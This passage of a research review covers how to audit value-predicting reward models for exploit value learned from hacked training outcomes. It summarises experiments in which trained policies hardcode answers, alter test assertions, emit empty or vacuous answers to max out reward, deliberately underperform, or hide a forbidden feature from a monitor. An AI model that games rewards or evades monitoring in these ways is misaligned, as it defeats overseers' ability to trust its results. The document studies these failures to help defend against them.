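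Suppose the rejected response scores 0.2, the preferred one 0.6 and the Hacker's 0.9. Then $G=0.3/0.4=0.75$. If the Hacker's response lies in a very different direction, with $C=0.2$, then $S=0.60$ and the response is a strong candidate for the exploit label. With $C=0.9$, $S$ is only 0.075.

The labels depend on the same activations that the Auditor reads, so the Auditor might learn to reproduce the direction test without learning anything more general about exploits. An excellent but unusual response could also get a high $S$.

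Beigi and colleagues tested the first concern by changing how they chose the exploit examples. The Auditor's average AUROC was 0.82 with the full filter, 0.78 with $G$ alone, and 0.80 with labels from task-specific measures. They also built a test set in which genuine responses lay in the unusual direction and exploits in the preferred one. A simple probe for direction fell to 0.43, below chance, but the full Auditor still reached 0.79. The direction test therefore explains little of the Auditor's performance.

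The Auditor could also take a shortcut by learning to recognize the Hacker's writing, because the exploit examples come from the Hacker and the genuine ones from a dataset. Labelling every Hacker response an exploit, with no filter, already gave an AUROC of 0.74. The training results are some evidence against this explanation, because the final policy wrote all its own responses and still learned to cheat less while solving more problems.

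In that final stage, the researchers froze the Auditor and multiplied each response's reward by a power of the Auditor's confidence. The coding task let a model solve the problem properly or cheat by hardcoding answers or changing test assertions. GPT-4 judged how often the model cheated. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training method | Gaming rate | Solved on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
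| No reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Penalty for moving away from the starting policy | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| ODIN, which uses two reward heads to separate out unwanted features | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| Adv-RM, which retrains the reward model on adversarial examples | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| InFoRM, which restricts the information the reward model can use | 36.1% | 36.0% |
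| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor also did better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, which suggests that reading the activations provided a benefit that the adversarial data alone did not. However, the Auditor did not bring cheating back to its original level.

Detection transferred poorly to code. An Auditor trained on code gaming detected it with an AUROC of 0.84, but Auditors trained on sycophancy and excessive length reached only 0.58 and 0.55 on the same task. Transfer between sycophancy and length was much better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Despite its weak detection, the sycophancy Auditor reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2% when used in training. Cheating also transferred. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%.

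A probe for setup actions therefore needs examples of tampering, since examples of flattery or padding may not help. It also needs audited labels. Beigi and colleagues designed their method for features that a reward model overvalues by mistake, and they note that flaws in the preference data may need other remedies. Inherited exploit value comes from a similar flaw in the training outcomes, so testers who used high-scoring training trajectories as genuine examples could teach the probe that successful hacks are genuine.

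### What a policy can explain about its evaluator

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what policies learn about a flawed evaluator before they start to exploit it. They trained language models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three available exploits. One exploit submits an object that counts as equal to anything, so any comparison with the right answer succeeds.

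The researchers' "direct probes" are questions, not classifiers on the model's activations. They show the model a problem and a fixed solution, then ask whether the solution is correct, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and how it could pass despite being wrong. Two other language models grade each answer from 0 to 5. The main score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers get at least 4.

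These questions measure what a model can explain when asked, which may differ from what it considers while solving a problem. The third question even suggests that a mismatch might exist. Still, the score helped predict hacking. In the main model, which has 14 billion parameters, the score passed 0.35 about 40 training steps before sustained hacking began. Models that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high scores hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later.

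Models with more evaluator knowledge did not always hack more. In a comparison of model families, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had the highest evaluator knowledge score, 0.82, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models. The researchers suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking, though they did not test this separately.

A change of reward produced a larger gap. When the researchers switched the main model to an accurate reward partway through training, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its knowledge score stayed at about 0.73. After they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A foresight model could similarly retain information about an exploit after developers correct its scores, and might quickly relearn the exploit's value from new contaminated outcomes.

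Beigi, Jin and Huang also looked at the activations just before the model answered each question. For each type of knowledge, they subtracted the average activations for low-graded answers from the average for high-graded ones. The resulting directions predicted the grades with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and 0.81 to 0.86 on held-out exploit families. With shuffled labels, the AUROCs were close to chance. These directions predict how well the model is about to answer, so they do not show that it represents the exploit when it isn't being asked about it.

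Removing the three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing any of the control directions. Accuracy on ordinary programming problems fell only slightly, from 0.61 to 0.59. However, more solutions failed the tests, so the intervention made the model less successful with the flawed evaluator but did not make it a better programmer.

### Does the score use the information?

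The main objection to any probe is that the information it decodes may have no effect on the score. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a small example. A probe used the models' activations to estimate how deeply brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67, but removing that information did not lower accuracy on the harder tests.

For a foresight model, testers can check this by removing the directions found by the probe. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the removal gives

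$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h.$$

The model then finishes its calculation from $h'$, and testers measure the setup premium again. If they do this in the last layer of a model with a linear score, they can compute the result exactly. Removing one direction $u$ changes the premium by

$$-(w_r^{\top}u)\,\bigl(u^{\top}(h_a-h_c)\bigr),$$

where $h_a$ and $h_c$ are the activations for the setup action and the control. The premium changes only if the score depends on $u$ and the two actions differ along it. In earlier layers, later calculations may amplify the change or compensate for it, so testers have to run the model.

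Removing the probe's directions should lower the premium to the audited difference, which may not be zero. Suppose the premium is 0.30 and the audited difference is 0.10, so the inherited value is 0.20. If removing the probe's directions lowers the premium to 0.12 and removing random directions leaves it at 0.29, the probe has probably found most of what carries the inherited value. If the premium instead falls to −0.10, the removal has also destroyed information about honest work. The removal should barely change scores on unrelated honest actions.

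Testers can also patch activations by replacing the setup action's values along these directions with the control's. This avoids setting a feature to zero when zero is an unusual value for it. They should also patch the setup action's values into the control. If this raises the control's score, the feature is sufficient to produce a premium in that context.

Adding up each component's contribution to the score is no substitute for patching. Nadaf compared the two methods in two preference reward models and found that they ranked components differently. On one pair of responses, a block in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 reward units, but patching it had almost no effect. Patching a block in the first layer changed the score by 30.31. The comparison used only three pairs per model, so the size of the disagreement is uncertain. Nadaf's library also lacks step-level attribution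 for process reward models.

In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test on a model that scores steps. They studied a process reward model for mathematics that sometimes gave high scores to wrong steps. In one case, it gave 0.973 to a step requiring a number to be at least 5 and at most −5. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into simpler features, and looked for features that were more active on wrong steps with high scores than on normal steps.

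They then estimated each score with a suspect feature present and absent, and averaged the two. For example, a step that would score 0.9 with the feature and 0.5 without it gets an adjusted score of 0.7 if both cases have equal weight. Song and colleagues report that this reduced high scores for wrong steps and improved final answers, while changing random features had little effect. The features were confounders such as style and step length, so the experiment supports intervening on features but doesn't show inherited exploit value.

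Testers should also check that removing a feature brings a foresight model's scores closer to the audited outcomes, because a large change could make them worse. In the experiment on true and false statements, *Decodability is Not Causality* found that removing features shared by the probe and the model changed 86 answers from true to false and only four from false to true, without improving the model's accuracy.

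### What a negative result leaves open

If the premium remains after the intervention, the removal may have failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) removed estimated directions for language identity from a model's activations, but a new probe trained afterward could still identify the language. Testers should therefore retrain their probe on the altered activations rather than rely only on the old one, which may fail only because the directions it used are gone.

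*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) drew no causal conclusion from an experiment on truth probes because of the same problem. After removal of the information in one layer, probes still recovered it with a score of 0.91 to 1.00. In a later layer the score fell to about 0.6, but those results were also too unclear to interpret.

A probe may also find nothing because testers looked in the wrong place. In vision models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that middle-layer activations affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could easily read the count from activations for the same image regions, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. In a foresight model, exploit knowledge could be spread over several tokens or appear only when the payoff step is close.

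Sometimes the score shows that a negative probe result is wrong. If a model with a linear score consistently rates setup actions above their matched controls, its last-layer activations must distinguish the two, because the score is a weighted sum of those activations. If a probe on the differences between paired activations finds nothing in that layer, it failed for some other reason, such as too little training data. Running the probe on the contaminated model, which has a known exploit in its training outcomes, can show whether the probe would have detected inherited value of the expected size.

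## What happens when a policy is trained against the foresight model?

If a foresight model has inherited exploit value, a policy trained on its predictions should take the setup action more often after it first tries that action. Testers can watch for this directly without a list of exploits, because the policy searches for them during training. The result is harder to interpret, because in most published experiments of this kind the policy went wrong for reasons unrelated to exploit payoffs in the training outcomes.

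### Running the test and tracing the cause

Testers freeze the foresight model so that it cannot change in response to the policy, then train the policy on the model's predictions in an isolated copy of the task. Exploits have to work in the copy, because otherwise the policy could never complete one. If the policy learns to tamper with files or graders, the isolation keeps it away from real ones, and testers should not reuse it afterwards.

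At short intervals, testers sample new trajectories and record the foresight model's average prediction, the training reward and the audited outcome. They record the training reward even if the policy never receives it, because it shows whether the policy has found behavior that the hackable reward scores highly or behavior that the foresight model overrates.

| Prediction | Training reward | Audited outcome | Likely explanation |
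|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The policy is doing better work |
| Rises | Rises | Stays flat or falls | The policy is completing an exploit, as inherited exploit value would lead it to do |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | Stays flat or falls | The policy has found behaviour that the model scores wrongly |
| Stays flat | Stays flat | Stays flat | The training was too weak, or the predictions gave the policy too little to learn from |

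A policy that also receives the environment's immediate reward might find the exploit without the model's help, so the second row does not prove inheritance. Testers should therefore train two more policies with the same starting point, settings and budget, one against the clean model and one against the contaminated model. If the share of trajectories with a setup action rises from 2% to 45% with the tested model, to 50% with the contaminated model and to 3% with the clean model, the best explanation is exploit payoffs in the training outcomes. If the share also reaches 45% with the clean model, something else caused the rise.

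*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* gives an example of this kind of tracing, although its models judge whether steps are correct and do not predict future success. A policy trained against a conventionally supervised model collapsed around iteration 30 and began giving empty or nearly empty answers. A policy trained against the unsupervised model lasted much longer. The two reward models differed in their labels and their training method, so the researchers kept the supervised method but used the labels that the unsupervised model had learned. The trivial hacking then disappeared, which suggests that the original labels had caused it. Comparing the tested foresight model with the clean one follows the same logic.

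Testers should also look for training that stalls. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses cases where a reward model gives a bad output a mediocre score, above the policy's current average but below the best output's score. The bad output is never optimal, but the policy can stay near it for a while and improve more slowly. A setup action with a modest inherited premium could have this effect, and testers would miss it if they watched only for a fall in the audited outcome.

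### Rising predictions and falling success

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) provides the clearest result for an actual foresight model. The researchers collected 10,000 rollouts from an agent, trained a process reward model to predict the value of each action, and trained a policy on its scores. On validation data, the process reward rose throughout training, while the success rate peaked and then declined. They also trained several reward models on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement between them would expose the problem, but all the scores rose together. They had no clean model for comparison and did not record a separate hackable reward, so the experiment shows overoptimization but does not identify what the model had overvalued.

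The ensemble's failure is especially relevant to inherited exploit value because, if every part of the training data contains the same successful exploit, every model in the ensemble will learn to value the setup action. Their agreement will then not be evidence that the models are free of inherited exploit value.

Testers can also apply optimization pressure without training a policy, by running a search that uses the model's scores to choose among many candidate steps. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared this kind of search with repeatedly sampling complete solutions. In one setting, search guided by a process reward model was more than 20% ahead at a sample size of 1 and about 5% behind at 32, so a test at one sample size could have favoured either method. Search guided by outcome value models, which estimate the eventual result from a partial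 solution, also fell behind as samples increased. Search is a quick first test for a foresight model, but it can only select from what the existing policy produces, whereas training can make a rare setup action common.

### Reward Under Attack

*Reward Under Attack* applied three levels of pressure to process reward models for mathematics: fixed edits, an optimized search for text that raises the score, and reinforcement learning. It tested two Skywork models, which are foresight models, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error. To score a whole solution, it used the last step's score for the Skywork models and the lowest step score for Qwen.

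For the first tier, GPT-4o made thousands of edits of eight types to existing solutions. The researchers used an automatic check and a manual review of large score changes to remove edits that did not work as intended. Four types kept the reasoning intact, and none changed either seven-billion-parameter model's score by more than 0.04 on average. The other four should have lowered the score substantially.

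| Edit that should lower the score | Average change, Qwen 7B | Average change, Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Adding a false assumption to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Pairing the solution with a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The researchers conclude that the models respond more to fluency than to logic. They describe Skywork as reliably penalizing a mismatched question and Qwen as largely failing to, but Qwen's average score dropped more than Skywork's. Scores varied widely within each type of edit, so an average can hide many solutions whose scores hardly changed.

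In the second tier, the researchers used the models' gradients to search for short sequences of tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimized each sequence on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, and tested it on eight solutions to AIME 2025 problems. In the third tier, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the AIME 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward.

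| Process reward model | Held-out score before the attack | Held-out score with 100 optimized tokens | Reward reached in reinforcement learning | Accuracy during that training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 | Above 0.8 | Near zero, with a peak of 3–4% |
| Skywork 7B | 0.320 | 0.377 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen 7B | 0.287 | 0.245 | 1.0 | 0% |

The main lesson of *Reward Under Attack* comes from its Qwen results. The token attack failed completely on this model. On the eight solutions used for the search, the score fell from 0.658 without added tokens to 0.437 with 100 of them. But when a policy was trained against the model with reinforcement learning, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps while accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had stopped solving problems and gave the same sentence every time, saying it would work through the problem step by step.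 Someone who had run only the first two tiers might have called this the most robust of the three models.

Both outcomes probably arise because a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores. Adding tokens therefore cannot raise the score of a solution that still contains a bad step. A policy can instead omit the bad step and write a single harmless sentence, which contains nothing to mark down. The token search could not find this hack because it could only add text to an existing solution. The search may also have been poor, since it ended with a lower score than adding nothing would have given.

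The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. To find out how much of its higher reward came from style, the researchers had its solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The starting policy's average score was 0.246, the trained policy's was 0.641, and the reworded solutions scored 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained, but it can hardly reflect better mathematics, because accuracy was near zero. A rewrite may also correct other features of the text, which is why Reber and colleagues compared two rewrites with each other. Such corrections are a less likely explanation for the drop in score here, because rewording had little effect on ordinary solutions in the first tier.

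Eight held-out solutions are too few to estimate precisely how well an attack transfers, and the 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% is about one correct answer. The policy was also too weak to solve these problems at the start, so it was unlikely to raise its reward by solving them correctly and had little accuracy to lose.

These results don't demonstrate inherited exploit value, because the ordinary reward in these tasks would be a comparison with the known answer, and neither policy was producing correct answers. Both results belong in the third row of the first table, where the model's score rises without a matching rise in the reward it should predict. A harmless opening sentence creates an additional problem for a foresight model, which might correctly predict that a capable solver would succeed from there, even though the policy never supplies the rest of the solution.

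### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

An agent may also fail to hack because it has learned very little, which probably explains the hacking rate of zero in Heath's experiments. He tested approval from his two classifiers, with and without calibration, as well as exact approval, a noisy version and a deliberately misspecified version. He also varied the amount of training data, the calibration method and the agent's planning horizon, and trained agents for 768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps.

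No agent with learned approval returned to strong reward hacking, but even the best one did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. Its average true return was −0.363. An agent that wanders until the 50-step limit loses 0.50, so the best agent probably ran out of time in most episodes. The hack takes longer than the honest solution, so an agent that manages one box in about one episode out of eight has little chance of completing the hack.

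Heath acknowledges that weak classifiers and short runs could both explain this. His 99.9% figure for exact approval came from the original team's much longer runs, so the results he compares differ in both the source of approval and the length of training. He also ran most settings only once, so differences between them could be due to chance.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) notes that training a policy on a learned reward cannot distinguish a bad reward from a failure to optimize it. Testers could separate the two with a competence check, training two more agents for the same 1,536 steps with the same code. One would receive exact approval and should learn the intended task. The other would receive approval computed from the value function of a policy that hacks, and should learn to block the camera. If the second agent cannot learn the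 hack, the zero with learned approval is uninformative. If both agents learn what they should, the zero is evidence that the learned approval does not favour the hack.

Even then, the evidence would be about a different kind of model. Heath's classifiers learned from labels that distinguish hacking from intended behaviour, and he subtracted the predicted hacking from the reward. A foresight model fitted to the measured reward would have neither the labels nor the subtraction to protect it.

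Competence also includes finding the setup action. If the starting policy takes it once in 100,000 actions and training samples 20,000 actions, the policy has about an 18% chance of ever trying it, assuming the rate stays constant. Testers can avoid this problem by starting some runs from a policy that already hacks, as Farquhar and colleagues did with MONA. If the foresight model assigns no extra value to the setup action, the policy should take it less often as training proceeds. If the hack survives, the foresight model may be sustaining it, and runs against the clean model will show whether another cause could sustain it.

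### How the optimizer changes the answer

The same scores can produce different behaviour depending on how the training algorithm combines them. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a process reward model, which was trained on human judgements of whether each step is correct and so was not a foresight model. Its method, PURE, credits a step with the minimum of its own and all later rewards, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning uses their sum.

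The following example, with made-up scores, has two steps of general thinking followed by two faulty steps of working.

| | Thinking | More thinking | Faulty step | Another faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step's own score | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Credit under summing | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Credit under the minimum | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Summing encourages the thinking and discourages the attempt to solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues saw exactly this in training, where the policy learned to produce only thinking steps. The minimum penalizes the whole response because of its worst step. Where the worst step comes earlier, the steps after it get no credit at all. In practice, PURE achieves nearly the same effect by giving each step's score $r_i$ the weight

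$$\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}},$$

and then summing as usual. When the temperature $T$ is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score.

With summing, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the policy averaged around 30% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and the best saved version of the policy averaged 49.3%, but reward hacking still set in at step 270. Using known answers as an additional reward for a tenth of the problems prevented the reward hacking and raised the average to 53.3%.

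The late hack was again an empty or irrelevant answer, such as a thank-you message. Taking the minimum could not prevent it because, in the example, stopping after the two thinking steps raises the minimum from −0.4 to 0.9, just as it raises the sum from 1.1 to 1.8. The minimum removes the benefit of adding high-scoring steps, but the policy can still benefit from avoiding every step that might score badly. Other policies fail by writing longer answers. In *PAPO* (2026), a policy trained only on process rewards fell to 2.4% accuracy on a set of olympiad problems, and its answers to harder problems became two to three times as long and drifted off topic. Testers therefore have to read the high-scoring outputs, since a check for short answers would have missed this failure.

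MONA goes further than PURE because it passes no later score back to an earlier step. This makes a large difference if a foresight model supplies the scores, because each prediction already includes the expected later reward, and adding predictions counts the same payoff repeatedly. Suppose a setup action raises the prediction by 0.05 at its own step and at each of the next 19. Undiscounted summing credits the action with an extra 1.0, while a MONA agent receives an extra 0.05. PURE avoids the repeated counting by taking the minimum score, but if every step of the exploit scores well, the minimum is also high and offers no other protection.

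MONA also does not remove the 0.05, which can still lead a greedy agent to choose the setup action. The agent may also prefer a vacuous step to real work if the vacuous step scores higher. Lengthening the agent's planning horizon adds a different risk. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues found that agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera even when approval came from a policy that did not hack, because more of the hackable environment reward then reached the earlier steps.

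A test with one optimizer is therefore weak evidence about the result with another. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the same point about preference reward models, where the result may depend on the algorithm, network, amount of computation and other settings. Testers should use the optimizer that developers intend to use, and then at least one stronger optimizer.

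Results also depend on the starting policy. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that learned rewards can fail to train a new policy from scratch. Testers may miss this failure if they examine only the policy trained alongside the reward. In *CriticHack* (2026), which tested visual rewards for robots, the reward model separated successes from failures and task success rose during training, yet the robots also acted on the wrong object more often. Most early failures made little progress and scored low, but reaching for the wrong object looked like progress and outscored competing attempts. The researchers could predict the problem before training by scoring the starting policy's failures. Testers of a foresight model could similarly check whether the policy's early setup actions outscore its honest actions from the same state.

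They should also measure outcomes often. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards. Long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct first appeared at step 361, and training had collapsed by step 365. The team normally saved a copy of the policy every 50 steps, so an audit at that interval would have found a working policy and then a broken one, with nothing in between to explain the change.

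### Retraining on the exploits that the test finds

Developers will want to repair any weakness that a policy finds. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) did this for preference reward models in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, using a method called Adv-RM. They trained an adversarial policy to write answers that the target model scores high and a second reward model scores low. Human judges then compared each answer with an ordinary one that the target had scored lower. For comparison, the researchers trained another policy on the target's score for three times the training length that gave the best results.

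| Target reward model | Adversarial policy's successes | Successes after ordinary overlong training |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% |

Ordinary overoptimization thus exposed far fewer errors than training a policy to look for them. Overoptimized answers were often still good, with small quirks such as too much formatting. The judges rated only about 50 pairs per method, but the differences are too large to attribute to chance.

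To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 adversarial answers to its training data as rejected examples and trained a new model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. Policies trained on the resulting rewards stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with conventional training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar. In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, Adv-RM reduced but did not eliminate gaming of the coding task.

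Adv-RM finds only errors on which the two reward models disagree, and the researchers note that it can miss answers that fool both. Two foresight models fitted to the same hackable outcomes would share their inherited exploit value, so the adversarial policy would get little reward for finding it. Testers could instead use the clean model as the second model. The policy would then get the most reward from actions that only the tested model scores highly, including setup actions whose value came from exploit rewards. No one appears to have published an experiment that does this.

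*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) adapts the idea to individual steps. A language model changes a correct step into a wrong one and earns a reward if the process reward model accepts it. The process reward model earns a reward for judging steps correctly. Automatic checks against a reference solution determine whether the changed step is wrong. Half of the process reward model's training steps are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the language model, so that the process reward model keeps detecting old errors.

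Training Gemma-3-12B on mathematics problems with the process reward model raised its accuracy on MATH500 from 76.8% to 86.8%. Accuracy reached 80.0% when only final answers earned reward and 83.0% with the strongest existing process reward model tested. The new process reward model also caught a step that divided by zero but led to the right answer, which the existing one accepted. This is encouraging, because a faulty step with a good outcome resembles a setup action. But the training labels describe whether a step is correct, and the reported accuracy does not show how the process reward and the true outcome changed over a long training run.

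The repaired model still missed some errors, such as applying a theorem without checking its conditions. A process reward model can learn only from the errors its opponent makes, and Juneja and colleagues suspect that the opponent had difficulty producing these. They also prove that their game has an equilibrium but do not claim that training reaches it.

Training a model to resist the exploits a test has found makes that test less informative. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds because their attack no longer worked, but by then they had twice trained the model to withstand it. The attack's failure shows that the repair succeeded against this way of searching, but it is much weaker evidence about other ways. They did train a new adversarial policy in each round rather than simply replay old examples, and the longer stable training is separate evidence of improvement. But the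 method, the starting language model and the rule for recognizing a weakness stayed much the same.

To keep part of the test uncontaminated, developers can reserve some exploit families, starting policies and optimizers for use after the last repair. If they change the model in response to the results, they need new reserves. Relabelling all the training outcomes with a better audit contaminates less of the test than teaching the model to reject the specific setup actions a policy found. It can also stop the model from assigning high value to exploits nobody has noticed, provided the audit does not reward them too.

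## How far can a passed audit certify the model as safe to optimize against?

A passed audit can show that a foresight model carries little exploit value of the kinds the audit can detect, in situations like those tested, when an agent applies limited optimization pressure. It cannot show that the model is safe no matter how much pressure the agent applies. Even the narrower conclusion holds only if the audit would have failed a model that had inherited an exploit.

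A clean result can mislead, as one of the Loan Applications experiments shows. Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent received a higher reward for using nationality in its summaries. It still never mentioned nationality openly and still hid it in the tone. They think the language model was already unlikely to mention nationality before training. The lack of monitor flags in the other runs was therefore weak evidence that the monitor's penalty had any effect.

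### Planting exploit value at known doses

Testers can measure an audit's sensitivity by running it on a series of contaminated models, each trained on data in which a different share of setup actions (the dose) leads to the exploit. The exploit should enter only through the training reward. If testers gave the setup action a high score directly, the model would not have to learn the link between the setup and a later reward, and the test would be easier than the real case.

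If the exploit adds 1 to the return, the expected premium equals the dose. The number of paired scores needed to detect a dose rises quickly as the dose shrinks. The figures below assume that the paired score differences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that the audited difference is zero. They are for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detection.

| Share of setup actions followed by the exploit | Expected premium | Independent pairs needed |
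|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 208 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 1,300 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 20,800 |

An audit with 400 pairs would almost always detect the 5% dose, detect the 2% dose about half the time, and nearly always miss the 0.5% dose. A greedy agent could still respond to the premium from the 0.5% dose if it lost nothing by taking the setup action.

The auditors should not know which models are contaminated. Someone outside the team should train the contaminated models, mix in clean ones and hand them all over under neutral names. Some of the clean models should have harmless quirks, such as a preference for long actions, so that auditors cannot succeed by flagging everything odd. Before they learn the answer, the auditors should write down how confident they are that each model is contaminated and their estimate of its premium.

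Testing a few contaminated models is not enough to show that an audit reliably detects the exploit. If auditors find it in ten out of ten, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. They would need 59 successes in a row to show, at the same confidence, that the rate is above 95%.

The audit's detection rate determines how much a clean result should reassure developers. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that their model has inherited an exploit, and the audit wrongly flags 10% of clean models. If the audit catches 90% of contaminated models, a clean result lowers the 30% to about 5%. If it catches 22%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 27%.

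### Success rates in auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another team tries to find it. No published game appears to have used foresight models, but games with chat models show how often auditors find a behaviour that the first team knows is there.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of targets, with 56 versions of a language model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as hardcoding test cases for impossible problems. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. All of them were then trained, by one of two methods, not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

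The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The target's training method mattered just as much. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, most tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

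A detection rate measured with one planting method can therefore be far too high for another. Testers of a foresight model should vary the exploit, the distance between setup and payoff, and the language model they start from. They should report the lowest detection rate along with the average.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that auditors can have the right evidence without recognising what it means. In the model that hardcoded test cases, an interpretability tool found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigators mostly kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and did not find the behaviour. A probe on a foresight model could produce similar clues, but someone would still have to think of the right setup action to insert.

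According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors found a hidden reward-hacking objective in a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. With so few teams, that result is consistent with a success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by adding benign decoys. The auditors received five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on capability tests. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had flagged all three benign models and missed one of the underperforming ones, so they classified only one of the five correctly. Once they could also train the models, they got two of five right. The teams played only one practice game and one full game, which Taylor and colleagues say is too little for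 statistical guarantees.

A foresight model should be easier to audit than these chat models if the auditors already know the exploit. Nobody has trained the model to conceal anything, and the auditors need only compare two of its scores. If nobody has listed the exploit, the search is at least as open-ended as in the games, and the auditors cannot question the model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by narrow extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Planted exploit value could be unrealistically easy to find for the same reason.

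### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an audit with adequate sensitivity examines 1,000 independent cases and finds no failure, where a failure is a case in which the model overrates an exploit by more than a stated margin. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

This equals 5% when $p$ is 0.3%, so testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. For other large samples, the limit is about $3/n$.

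The calculation assumes that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 cases are only different wordings of 20 exploits, the upper limit on the failure rate could rise from 0.3% to 14%. The calculation also assumes that the audit detects every failure that occurs in those cases. If it detects only 60% of them, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.5%.

A rate of 0.3% sounds low, but an optimizer does not draw one case at a time. In a best-of-$N$ search, the agent produces $N$ candidates and the foresight model's favourite wins. An exploit that occurs in 0.1% of candidates turns up in a search over 1,000 of them with probability

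$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

At the audit's limit of a 0.3% failure rate, the probability of at least one failure among 1,000 candidates is 95%. A rate that would usually produce a failure in 1,000 test cases will usually produce one in 1,000 candidates too.

| Clean independent cases | 95% limit on the exploit rate | Chance of an exploit among 1,000 candidates, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
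| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.0051% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 3% |

To keep the chance below 5%, testers need about 58 clean cases for every candidate in the search, so 1,000 clean cases are enough for a search over about 17 candidates.

These are the chances that the search contains an exploit. The search returns the exploit only if the foresight model scores it above every other candidate. An exploit has no special advantage without inherited value, but it will often receive the highest score if its inherited value is large, so the size of the overestimate matters as well as its frequency.

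### Why optimization voids the bound

The 0.3% limit holds for the distribution testers sampled, and training moves the policy away from that distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes this problem for preference reward models. A reward model can be accurate on average over its comparison data, yet optimization can concentrate where its errors are large and positive. The trained policy may also produce outputs that were rare or absent in the reward model's training data.

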